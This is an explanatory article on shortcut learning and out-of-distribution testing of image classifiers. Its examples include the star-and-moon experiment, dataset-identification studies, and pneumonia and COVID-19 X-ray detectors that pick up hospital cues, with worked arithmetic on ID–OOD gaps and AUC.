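# Testing image models on data from new sources: out-of-distribution benchmarks and shortcut learning

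## What a shortcut is, and why a test set from the same source misses it

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label such as "cow", "pneumonia" or "star". Most current classifiers are neural networks, functions with many adjustable numbers that developers fit to a collection of labelled images. Developers then test the classifier on pictures that weren't used in the fitting, usually taken from the same collection. An out-of-distribution benchmark uses test pictures from a different source, such as another hospital, other cameras, or drawings instead of photographs, and many classifiers score far lower on it.

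A common explanation for a lower score on data from a new source is shortcut learning. If nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a network can do well by detecting grass, and it will then miss a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many such cases under this name, including a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. Other things can also lower the score on a new source, and the score alone does not show the cause.

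### Training and the random split

Training adjusts the network's numbers to make its average error over the training images as small as the procedure can. Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* explains that this is a substitute for what developers want, which is a low error over every image the classifier will be given. They cannot collect all those images, so they minimise the error over a sample and hope that the sample resembles the rest.

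To check that hope, they shuffle the collection before training and set part of it aside, say 2,000 images out of 10,000. Because the split is random, both parts have the same mix of classes, cameras, backgrounds and labelling mistakes, apart from sampling noise. The training and test images are then independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they are independent draws from the same probability distribution over pairs of image and label. Such test images are called in-distribution (ID). Images are out-of-distribution (OOD) if their source, or the procedure that produced them, differs systematically from that of the training images. This systematic difference is called a distribution shift. The ID–OOD gap is a classifier's accuracy on ID test images minus its accuracy on OOD ones.

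The random split is a good check against memorisation, because a network that has only stored its training images will fail on the 2,000 it has not seen. But it will not reveal that a network relies on a peculiarity found in both the training and test images. The same textbook chapter describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on pictures from a game engine. The detector did very well on test pictures from that engine but failed badly in a real car, because it had learned to recognise the one simple texture the engine used for every roadside.

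### Rules that pass one test and fail the next

Geirhos and colleagues sort the rules that a classifier could follow by the tests they pass. Only some of all possible rules fit the training images. Some of these rely on accidents of the training sample and fail on new images from the same source, which is overfitting. The rest also pass the same-source test. A rule in this last group is a shortcut if it fails on images that differ systematically from those in the same-source test, and the intended rule works on those images too. The intended rule depends on what people want from the classifier, and for recognizing objects it is usually based on shape.

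They illustrate this with a small experiment. The training set was 4,000 images, each showing one star or one moon on a canvas of 200 by 200 pixels. Stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left quarter, and moons in the top left or bottom right. They trained a fully connected network, in which every unit in a layer takes input from every unit in the layer before. It reached 100% accuracy in training and easily classified new images that followed the same layout. When they placed the shapes anywhere on the canvas, accuracy over 2,000 images fell to 51.0%, about chance, because the network had learned where the shapes appear and almost nothing about what they look like.

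A second network, trained on the same 4,000 images, scored 100% on both sets. It was a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the whole picture and, in this design, averages their responses at the end. Training on these images therefore doesn't always produce the location rule. But an OOD test rules out only the shortcuts that fail on it, and this one couldn't rule out a shortcut based on size. Moons are smaller than stars in this dataset, so a rule that counts white pixels would also score 100% wherever the shapes appear. Only a test with random sizes would expose it.

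A convolutional network can take the location shortcut, although Geirhos and colleagues say in a footnote that its design prevents this. In *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020), Kayhan and van Gemert trained a small convolutional network to classify whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. In the training images, the blocks were near the top for one class and near the bottom for the other. With the image's border padded with zeros, as is common, the network scored 99.8% on test images with the same positions and 8.4% on images with the positions swapped. A score so far below 50% means that the network followed location even when the colours contradicted it. Filters behave differently near the image's edge, and the network can use this to locate the blocks. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) reports that padding with zeros gives a network more information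 about position than other common kinds of padding. When Kayhan and van Gemert changed the padding so that every filter covered every pixel equally often, accuracy was 89.7% on both test sets.

### A worked example with two cues

In the star-and-moon images, the false cue matched the label perfectly, but real false cues are usually imperfect. Suppose a classifier has to separate cows from camels, which are equally common, and has two cues. The animal's shape indicates the right label in 80% of images from every source. The background, grass or sand, indicates the right label in 95% of images from the training source, 50% from a new source A, and 90% from a new source B.

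| Rule | Home test | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the shape | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Follow the background | 95% | 50% | 90% |
| ID–OOD gap of the background rule | | 45 points | 5 points |

The background rule scores 15 points higher than the shape rule on the home test, so anyone who picks the better classifier by that test will pick the shortcut. On source A, the shape rule scores 30 points higher. The link between background and label is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in some sources but not in others.

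Even a classifier that can use both cues will learn the shortcut if it is trained only on home images. If the two cues err independently, then out of 1,000 home images, both are right on 760, only the background is right on 190, only the shape is right on 40, and neither is right on 10. When the cues disagree, the background is right 190 times out of 230, so the best policy on home images is to follow the background every time, and ERM carried out perfectly learns to do this. Ten times as many home images would only give more precise estimates of the background's 95% accuracy and the shape's 80%.

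The home test contains some evidence against the background rule, which gets all 50 images with misleading backgrounds wrong. The 95% average hides these errors, but someone who had labelled the backgrounds could score those images separately. That would have been impossible with the stars and moons, because no image from the home source broke the pattern.

Source B is more worrying in practice. A developer who tested only on it would see accuracy fall by 5 points, with the background rule still 10 points ahead of shape, and might reasonably conclude that the classifier recognises animals. The background rule beats shape, as it does at home, on any source where the background is right more than 80% of the time. A small drop in accuracy therefore does not rule out a shortcut, because the cue may still predict the label in the new source.

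A large gap also doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut. Suppose another source has dark, blurred pictures in which even shape predicts the correct label only 60% of the time. A classifier that relies on shape alone then loses 20 points without using a shortcut.

### Why networks prefer easy cues

The background was the better cue in the test set from the same source, but networks can also favor a cue that is less reliable than its rival. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates a cue's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label in training, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it from the input. The study used artificial data in which the two could be set independently. When two cues were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. In one setting, the intended cue was right 90% of the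 time and the shortcut cue 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong. The networks relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would, and adding layers increased this bias. Linear models, which only add up weighted inputs, showed little of it.

In images, a cue's availability can depend simply on its size. The same team drew images with a coloured circle and a coloured square, each colour carrying one cue, and a standard image network favoured the larger object even when its colour was the less reliable cue. In photographs, the background usually takes up more space than the object. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with altered backgrounds, the team held the bird's reliability as a cue at 99% and varied the background's. As the background became more reliable, accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell far more steeply than it would for an optimal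 classifier. Accuracy recovered somewhat when the team enlarged the bird, cut away patches of background or removed the background's colour.

Size is only one factor in which cue a network learns. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) gave networks several equally valid cues and found that they consistently preferred some over others, such as colour over orientation. Geirhos and colleagues attribute what is easy for a network to the combination of its architecture, training data, measure of error and fitting procedure. Once a simple predictor works, the usual measure of error provides little pressure to learn more, and the usual fitting procedure tends towards simple functions. Recent theory has made parts of this exact for small cases. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a task whose true answer depends on two inputs in combination,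 and proves that a spurious cue dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. In the experiments of *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), cues that correlated more closely with the label were easier to learn. It is less clear how far such proofs apply to large networks and photographs.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut. Hermann and colleagues count only the reliance beyond that of an optimal classifier as shortcut bias. By that measure, the cow classifier has no bias, because the optimal classifier for data from the original source also relies on the background. Under the taxonomy of Geirhos and colleagues, however, this reliance on the background is a shortcut.

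### What can change between two sources

*Environment and Distribution Shift* distinguishes three kinds of change. In covariate shift, the images change but the correct label for a given image does not, as when the training set has photographs of cats and dogs and the test set has cartoons of them. In label shift, the classes become more or less frequent, but the images within each class stay the same. In concept shift, the correct label for a given image changes, for instance because doctors have revised the criteria for a diagnosis.

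Label shift can change a classifier's accuracy even if it recognizes each class as well as before. If a classifier is right on 90% of cats and 60% of dogs, its accuracy is 75% on a source with equal numbers of each, but 63% on a source with nine dogs to every cat. Concept shift is more severe, because no rule learned from the old labels can be right on images that people now label differently.

The cow example fits this scheme awkwardly. A cow on sand is still a cow, so the label for the whole image has not changed and the case would count as covariate shift under the textbook definition. But the label to expect from the background alone has changed. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) bases its division of shifts on this point. It assumes one fixed labelling rule and looks at the features that play no part in it. Diversity shift comes from features that occur in only one of the two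 sources, while correlation shift comes from features that occur in both but go with different labels. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift, and attributes correlation shift to some hidden variable that influences both the cue and the label.

Ye and colleagues give each kind of shift a number between 0 and 1. To measure correlation shift, they take the change in label probabilities at each value of a feature, weight it by how common that value is in both sources, add the results and halve the total. For the cow classifier's background, this gives 0.45 between home and source A and 0.05 between home and source B, which match the background rule's losses of 45 and 5 points. Real images do not come with a list of features, so they trained a network to predict which source an image came from and measured the shifts in the features it learned.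 Most existing datasets showed mainly one kind of shift. PACS, which includes photographs and several styles of drawing and painting, and Terra Incognita, which comes from wildlife cameras, showed mainly diversity shift. Colored MNIST, which contains handwritten digits and reverses the link between colour and label from training to test, showed mainly correlation shift. A shortcut that relies on grass can fail under either kind, because the new source may show camels on grass or have no grass at all.

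*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) is about flagging inputs that look unfamiliar, which is a different task from labelling them correctly.

### Building an OOD test

Unlike a random split of one collection, a distribution shift has to be designed. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists ways that image datasets have created shifts, including other institutions, camera locations, artistic styles, new backgrounds and artificial corruptions. These can be grouped into three methods. Researchers can collect images from another source, which gives realistic pictures but changes many things at once. They can collect images under controls, asking photographers to vary chosen properties such as background, rotation and viewpoint. Or they can edit existing images, for example by adding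 blur or by giving a cat the skin texture of an elephant. Editing comes closest to changing only one cue, but it produces pictures that no camera would have taken.

Geirhos and colleagues set three conditions for a good out-of-distribution test. The test data must clearly differ in distribution from the training data, whether or not people can see the difference. The test must have a well-defined intended solution, which rules out training on photographs and testing on white noise. Most current models should also struggle with it, because time is limited and many conceivable tests are uninformative.

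Under the last condition, if researchers keep only the tests on which models fail, the published benchmarks will make failure look more common than it is across new sources in general. The authors also expect these benchmarks to need replacing as models improve. More important for diagnosis, none of the conditions requires that only one thing differ between the home images and the new ones. A test can therefore meet all three without showing whether a classifier failed because it lost a cue it should never have used or because the new pictures were harder.

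## Photo collections that a classifier can tell apart

Researchers who build photo collections for object recognition usually want a varied sample of the visual world. If two collections were both fair samples of that world, nobody could tell which one a given photograph came from. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros turned this into a test called Name That Dataset and ran it on twelve collections. They included ImageNet, a very large set gathered from the internet; PASCAL VOC, the basis of a yearly competition; and Caltech-101, whose images of 101 kinds of object were found through Google.

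A linear classifier trained on 1,000 images from each collection learned to predict which collection an image came from, instead of what object it showed. It used simple measurements of the image, such as the pixels of a tiny thumbnail or counts of edge directions. With the best of four sets of measurements, it identified the source of new images correctly 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Accuracy was still rising when all the training images had been used.

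Some of this is unsurprising, because the collections had different purposes. Some showed whole scenes and others single objects, and the classifier mostly confused collections of the same kind. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cars, cropped from the pictures in five collections. The classifier correctly identified the source of 61% of the cars, while random guessing would get 20%. Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and in LabelMe small objects often hid part of the car.

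### Training on one collection and testing on another

Torralba and Efros tested whether such differences matter for recognising objects, using six collections that all had labelled cars and people. For each collection, they trained one classifier to find images with cars and another to find images with people, then ran every classifier on all six collections. Each test used 50 images with the object and 1,000 without.

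They scored the results by average precision. The classifier ranks the test images by how strongly it predicts the object. For each image that contains the object, one calculates the percentage of images ranked at or above it that contain the object. Average precision is the mean of these percentages. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one would score about 5 here, because about 5% of the images contain the object.

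For cars, the average score was 53.4 when training and test images came from the same collection and 27.5 when they came from different ones. Four of the six collections later became VLCS, a benchmark for training on several sources and testing on another. The table gives some of the results.

| Object and training collection | SUN09 | LabelMe | PASCAL | ImageNet | Caltech-101 | MSRC | Percent drop |
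|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, ImageNet | 11.4 | 29.6 | 36.0 | 57.4 | 52.3 | 42.7 | 40% |
| Car, PASCAL | 10.1 | 25.5 | 35.2 | 43.9 | 44.2 | 39.4 | 7% |
| Car, same as test | 28.2 | 34.0 | 35.2 | 57.4 | 96.9 | 68.4 | |
| Person, ImageNet | 8.9 | 11.1 | 11.8 | 20.7 | 76.7 | 61.0 | −63% |
| Person, same as test | 16.1 | 26.6 | 20.7 | 20.7 | 99.6 | 78.4 | |

The last column shows percent drop, which Torralba and Efros used to summarise each classifier. It is the home score minus the mean score on the other collections, divided by the home score. The ImageNet car classifier scored 57.4 at home and averaged 34.4 on the other five collections, so it lost 23.0 points, or 40% of its home score.

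The same calculation gives an odd result for people. The ImageNet person classifier scored 20.7 on ImageNet and averaged 33.9 on the other five collections, which the published table lists as a drop of minus 63% (the rounded scores give minus 64%). Only Caltech-101 and MSRC raised the average, and people are easy to find in both. Classifiers trained and tested on those collections scored 99.6 and 78.4, respectively. On the other three collections, the ImageNet classifier scored between 8.9 and 11.8, about half its score on ImageNet.

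Percent drop compares scores on different test sets, so it reflects both the classifier's weakness on new sources and the difficulty of the tests. Comparing scores within a column avoids this, because the test images stay the same and only the training collection changes. On each of the five other collections, the ImageNet person classifier did worse than the classifier trained on that collection. It averaged 33.9, compared with 48.3 for those classifiers, a loss of 30%. For cars, the averages were 34.4 and 52.5, a loss of 35%. The two ImageNet classifiers therefore lost similar amounts, although their percent drops are 40% and −63%.

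Percent drop can also rank training collections wrongly. The car classifier trained on PASCAL had a drop of 7%, compared with 40% for the one trained on ImageNet, yet the ImageNet classifier scored higher on all four collections that neither was trained on. PASCAL's drop is small largely because its own test is hard, and the PASCAL classifier scored only 35.2 on it.

Shortcuts can also skew the column comparison. A classifier trained on Caltech-101 can exploit any peculiarity that its training images share with Caltech-101's test images, which may explain part of its lead over the ImageNet classifier. The comparison does measure how much performance on a given test drops when the training images come from another dataset. Torralba and Efros quantified this loss for car detectors, which must locate the car as well as recognize it. On PASCAL's test, one LabelMe car was as useful for training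 as 0.26 PASCAL cars, so a developer would need almost four times as many LabelMe cars to reach the same score.

Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015), in *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*, object to percent drop for another reason, which is that it discards the home score. A fall from 100 to 25 and a fall from 25 to about 6 are both drops of 75%, but the second classifier hardly worked to begin with. They propose a measure that starts from the plain difference between the home score S and the mean score elsewhere M:

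CD = 1 / (1 + e^(−(S − M)/100))

CD expresses the ID–OOD gap on another scale. A value of 0.5 means no difference, and higher values mean a larger drop in score on other datasets. With scores between 0 and 100, CD cannot exceed 0.73.

The choice of measure changed one of their conclusions. They trained classifiers on 40 kinds of object from the Caltech-256 collection, first with older hand-designed image measurements and then with features from a neural network. The network's features improved the classifier everywhere but most at home, where its score rose from 25 to 73. The gap therefore widened from 13 points to 35, and CD rose from 0.53 to 0.58. Percent drop fell from 51.5% to 47.9%, which on its own would look like better generalisation.

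CD uses the same two averages, so it does not solve the problem with the ImageNet person classifier, for which its value would be 0.47. Tommasi and colleagues treat values below 0.5 as a warning that little can be concluded from the scores on other collections.

### Four kinds of bias

Torralba and Efros suggest four reasons why the scores fell, including selection, capture and label bias. Selection bias comes from how pictures are chosen. For instance, a collection may contain street scenes or the results of a keyword search. Capture bias comes from how people photograph things. They nearly always put the object in the centre, and in an image search for "mug" almost every handle pointed right. Label bias arises when annotators give the same thing different names, such as "grass" and "lawn", and is a case of concept shift.

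Negative-set bias comes from the pictures that don't show the object. To learn what a car is, a classifier also needs pictures without cars, and every collection has its own sample of these. Torralba and Efros give the example of boats. Nearly all boats are photographed on water, so a classifier can find them by detecting water unless the training set also has many pictures of rivers, lakes and seas without boats.

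Torralba and Efros tested separately for bias in the background images. They ran each car detector on cars from its own collection, first with background images from that collection and then with the same number drawn from all six collections. In the second test, average precision fell by 20% for SUN09, 18% for LabelMe and 16% for PASCAL, so these detectors wrongly detected cars in some unfamiliar backgrounds. The ImageNet detector improved by 8%, which Torralba and Efros attribute to the variety of its background images. The Caltech-101 result did not change, probably because the cars in that collection are so easy to find.

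Tommasi and colleagues ran the reverse test on cows, using features from a neural network. A classifier trained on a version of MSRC scored 97.7 on that collection, but averaged 21 on three others when the pictures with and without cows both came from those collections. When they took the pictures without cows from the training collection instead, the average rose to 57. Much of the drop therefore came from unfamiliar pictures without cows, although cows from the other collections were still harder to recognise.

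Neither study measures how much each of the four biases contributes to the total loss. A photographer's habits and a keyword search can both produce a collection full of side views, and the test scores would be the same in either case.

### The same test on web-scale collections

Over the decade after 2011, researchers built larger and more varied collections than those of that year. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated Name That Dataset on three of the newer ones. YFCC has 100 million pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, CC has 12 million captioned pictures from the web, and DataComp has a billion pictures filtered from a large archive of web pages. Liu and He trained a neural network on a million images from each collection and tested it on 10,000 others from each. The network identified the source correctly 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for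 guessing.

A version of the network with only 7,000 parameters, compared with 27 million in the original, still reached 72.4% accuracy. Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning averaged only 45.4%, even though they could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked.

Liu and He tried all 20 combinations of three collections out of six. The network's accuracy was above 80% for 16 of them. The lowest accuracy, 62.8%, was for a combination that included both DataComp and LAION, which come from the same web archive and went through similar filtering.

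To check that the network had not just memorised pictures, Liu and He trained a network to tell apart three fake collections, all drawn at random from YFCC so that they had no real differences. With up to 10,000 images in each collection, the network could reach 100% on the training images by memorising them, but it scored about 33% on new images, the same as guessing. The real collections must therefore differ in ways that recur from image to image.

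### Which properties give the source away

Liu and He could not say what those differences were. One possibility was that the network detected traces of processing, such as file compression, that people cannot see. To disrupt such traces, they retrained and retested the network on degraded images. Accuracy was 78.1% with heavy blur, 75.1% with strong noise and 68.4% when they shrank the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels. They concluded that the network used more than these traces.

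In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) tested the possible cues one at a time. They converted images from the same three collections into forms that keep only some of the information and trained a new network on each form. Their shorter training lowered the reference score on ordinary images to 82.0%.

| What the network received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0% |
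| Fine detail only (high spatial frequencies) | 79.2% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each pixel | 73.1% |
| Map of object types, such as wall or sky | 69.8% |
| One-sentence caption written by a model | 63.8% |
| Pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour of the image | 48.5% |

The classifier beats chance on every form of the images, but the scores partly reflect the same differences, so they can't be added up to show how much each form contributes. The caption result is the clearest evidence that the collections differ in content, because captions contain no pixels. Zeng and colleagues found that YFCC has darker pictures and more outdoor scenes and groups of people, while DataComp has many logos, other graphics, and products on plain backgrounds. They attribute DataComp's content partly to its makers' filter, which favoured pictures resembling those in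 ImageNet.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that most of the accuracy comes from a more trivial source, the traces left by resizing. The original pictures differ in size from one collection to another, and networks need inputs of a fixed size. Shrinking a large picture leaves different traces from enlarging a small one. Blur and noise of the kind that Liu and He used may not remove these traces.

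Saleknia and Sabokrou's most direct evidence comes from giving meaningless computer-generated textures to three networks trained on the same three collections. Of 1,000 textures made at 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. At 640 by 640 pixels, a common size in CC, they assigned about half to CC. Saleknia and Sabokrou also shrank every training and test image to 112 by 112 pixels and enlarged it again, to make the traces more alike. Accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%.

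The textures show that these networks respond to size when a picture has no content. It is less certain how much size contributes on real photographs. Shrinking to 112 pixels also removes detail, so the fall of about 15 points overstates the effect of the traces, and the remaining accuracy is still twice the rate of guessing. The images were also prepared differently. Saleknia and Sabokrou resized each whole picture to a square, which distorts pictures of other shapes, while Liu and He kept the proportions and cut a square from the middle. Liu and He's network still scored 78.4% on images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

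Saleknia and Sabokrou also tried to measure content alone. They took features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, sorted the images into three groups by similarity, and matched the groups to the collections as well as possible. This gave 47% accuracy, which they call near chance. But grouping finds the broadest divisions among the images, which need not be those that separate the collections, so the 47% is better read as a low estimate of how much their content differs. Resizing also does not easily explain the 64% accuracy from captions. The collections appear to differ in both content and processing, and no experiment so far has reliably measured how much each contributes.

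### From a recognisable source to a shortcut

A network that can identify the source of an image uses a cue that an object classifier might also learn. The cue's usefulness to the object classifier depends on how the labels are distributed across the sources. Suppose a developer pools 1,000 images from each of two collections, and cars appear in 900 images from the first and 100 from the second. A rule that answers "car" for every image from the first collection and "no car" for every image from the second is right on 1,800 of the 2,000 images without detecting any cars. If cars appear in 500 images from each collection, the same rule is right on only 1,000, however easy the collections are to tell apart. Pooled chest X-rays can resemble the first case when one hospital has far more sick patients than another.

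Torralba and Efros trained each car classifier on a single collection. Any signature shared by all the images in that collection appeared with and without a car, so it could not help the classifier detect cars. The fall from 53.4 to 27.5 is therefore no evidence that the classifiers recognised the source. They may have used shortcuts inside a collection, like the water under the boats, or they may have seen too few kinds of car. Tommasi and colleagues make a related argument, that Name That Dataset gives little insight into how well a model trained on one collection will do on another.

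Even networks that were not trained to identify an image's source encode information about it. Liu and He trained a linear classifier on the features of a frozen network that had learned from ImageNet without labels. The classifier identified whether an image came from YFCC, CC or DataComp with 76.2% accuracy. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) similarly tested 47 networks for individual traces of how an image was captured or processed. For some networks, a linear classifier could identify the level of compression, sharpening or resizing from the features with more than 80% accuracy.

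Ramos and colleagues then tested whether such traces affect object recognition. They predicted each test image's label from the labels of the training images with the most similar features, and controlled how every image was processed. In one condition, only training images of the correct class were processed in the same way as the test image. In another, only those of the wrong classes were. The traces could improve recognition when they matched the correct class and harm it when they matched the wrong ones. These pairings were artificial, but they show that traces can affect predicted object labels, which can't be concluded from a classifier's ability to identify an image's source.

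## Chest X-rays and tissue slides from different hospitals

Hospitals treat different patients, so the source of a medical image is often correlated with its label. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three hospital systems in the United States. Pneumonia was about thirty times as common in X-rays from one system as in those from the other two.

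| Hospital system | X-rays | Mean age of patients | Labelled as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai, New York | 42,396 | 63 | 34.2% |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 47 | 1.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 50 | 1.0% |

Researchers trained a convolutional network on X-rays from Mount Sinai, from NIH, or from both, and tested each version on patients who were not in its training data. They used X-rays from Indiana only as an external test set.

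### Measuring a detector of a rare disease

At NIH, a rule that always predicts "no pneumonia" is right 98.8% of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure. Medical studies usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, instead. The network gives each X-ray a score, and doctors choose a threshold above which they treat the X-ray as positive. A lower threshold flags more of the X-rays with pneumonia but also more of those without it. The ROC curve plots the proportion of X-rays with pneumonia that are flagged against the proportion without pneumonia that are flagged, for every threshold.

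The area under this curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Each comparison takes one image of each kind, so the AUC stays the same under label shift alone, when a disease becomes rarer or more common but the images of each kind do not change.

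| Training X-rays | Mount Sinai test | NIH test | Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.085 lower on NIH images than on Mount Sinai images, and the one trained at NIH scored 0.055 lower on Mount Sinai images than on NIH images. Comparing scores within a column keeps the test images the same and gives different gaps. On the Mount Sinai test, the NIH-trained network scored 0.107 lower than the Mount Sinai-trained one, while on the NIH test, the Mount Sinai-trained network scored only 0.033 lower than the NIH-trained one.

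Neither of these networks did significantly worse in Indiana than on X-rays from its own hospital system, but Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the NIH network there ran from 0.644 to 0.807, so a substantial drop could have gone undetected. The network trained on both systems dropped the most, from 0.931 on the pooled test to 0.815 in Indiana.

### How well the hospital alone predicts pneumonia

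The network scored 0.931 on the pooled test, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images that make up that test. The difference in pneumonia rates between the two sources can explain the higher pooled score.

Suppose a model recognises only the hospital, giving every Mount Sinai X-ray the same high score and every NIH X-ray the same low one. Across the two systems, 91.5% of the 15,868 X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20.1% of the 138,648 without it. Those proportions determine how often the model correctly ranks a random pair of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without.

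| X-ray with pneumonia | X-ray without pneumonia | Share of pairs | Model's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.1% | Correct |
| Either hospital | Same hospital | 25.2% | Tie |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% | Wrong |

The AUC is 0.731 plus half of 0.252, or 0.857. Zech and colleagues tried such a rule on their pooled test images and got an AUC of 0.861. The rule uses no information from the lungs, and its AUC within either hospital would be 0.5.

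The network trained on both systems may have combined this cue with real signs of disease. By the same arithmetic, a model that ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, and ordered the X-rays within each hospital as well as the network did, would score 0.929, close to the network's 0.931.

The match does not prove that the network worked this way. The network trained only at Mount Sinai scored 0.862 on the pooled test, well above its score on either hospital alone, yet it had trained on no NIH images and so could not have learned which hospital had more pneumonia. It may have given Mount Sinai's X-rays higher scores because the patients there looked sicker. The network trained on both systems also had the highest score of the three in Indiana, though the confidence intervals overlap. Pooling the training data may not have harmed that network, but the pooled test greatly overstated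 its performance.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect which hospital an X-ray came from. It correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH test X-rays, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture to show the patient's left or right side, but the network could identify the hospital without it. In a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, each divided into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per X-ray, any one of which was enough, identified NIH with at least 95% confidence.

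Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem. A network could tell without error whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, where pneumonia rates were 41.1% and 32.8% respectively. The researchers inspected the images by hand and found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

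### Changing the pneumonia rates

Zech and colleagues tested whether networks use the hospital as a cue by varying how strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two hospital systems. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the hospitals varied. They trained a network on each set and tested it on new patients from the same mixture and on patients from Indiana. The "hospital alone" column is derived from the pneumonia rates, using the calculation above.

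| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | Hospital alone | Same mixture | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.758 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.711 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.500 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.711 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.758 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia rates were equal across the hospitals, knowing the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, and the network scored about the same in Indiana as on its own mixture. As the rates moved apart, the score on the mixture rose, whichever hospital had more pneumonia. This is hard to explain unless the networks used the hospital or something closely tied to it.

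The evidence that this made the models worse elsewhere is weaker. The Indiana scores were lower for all four sets with unequal rates, but their confidence intervals all overlap with the one for equal rates.

### COVID-19 and the collection as a perfect cue

In 2020, several teams reported very accurate COVID-19 detectors for chest X-rays. Many had taken all their positive images from one collection and all their negative images from another, so any systematic difference between the collections was enough to tell the two classes apart. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined what such detectors learn.

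The study used two datasets. The first followed common practice, combining 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 negative ones from NIH. The second was meant to be more uniform, with positive and negative X-rays from the same region of Spain. But its negative X-rays came from one hospital and its positive ones from several, and the two groups covered different periods.

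DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. With one training set, the AUC fell from 0.992 on test images from the same dataset to 0.76 on images from the other. With the other training set, it fell from 0.995 to 0.70. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost 47% and 60% of their advantage over guessing. Taking the images from one region did not prevent the loss.

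DeGrave and colleagues first made saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a network's answer. Their method gradually turns a reference X-ray into the one under study and adds up how strongly the answer responds to each pixel along the way. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left-right markers, the edges of the image and the patient's shoulders.

The researchers then trained a second kind of network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and vice versa. The network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of COVID-19, but also added or removed markers and altered the images' borders. The detectors reliably gave the altered images the opposite diagnosis, so the changes included most of what the detectors relied on. Because the network made these changes all at once, the contribution of each cue remained unclear.

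Finally, DeGrave and colleagues edited one feature at a time. They swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50%. For the positive image it fell only from above 99.9% to about 99%, so the marker was not the only cue. Of 1,000 random patches of the same size, almost none had as large an effect when swapped. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they usually appeared in positive images, multiplied the predicted odds by several hundred, though the probability stayed below 1%.

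These edits show that the markers and shoulder position affected the detector's answers, but not how much of its average performance depended on either. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease. This conclusion goes beyond the measured drop in performance and assumes that shortcuts also contributed to the score on the other dataset.

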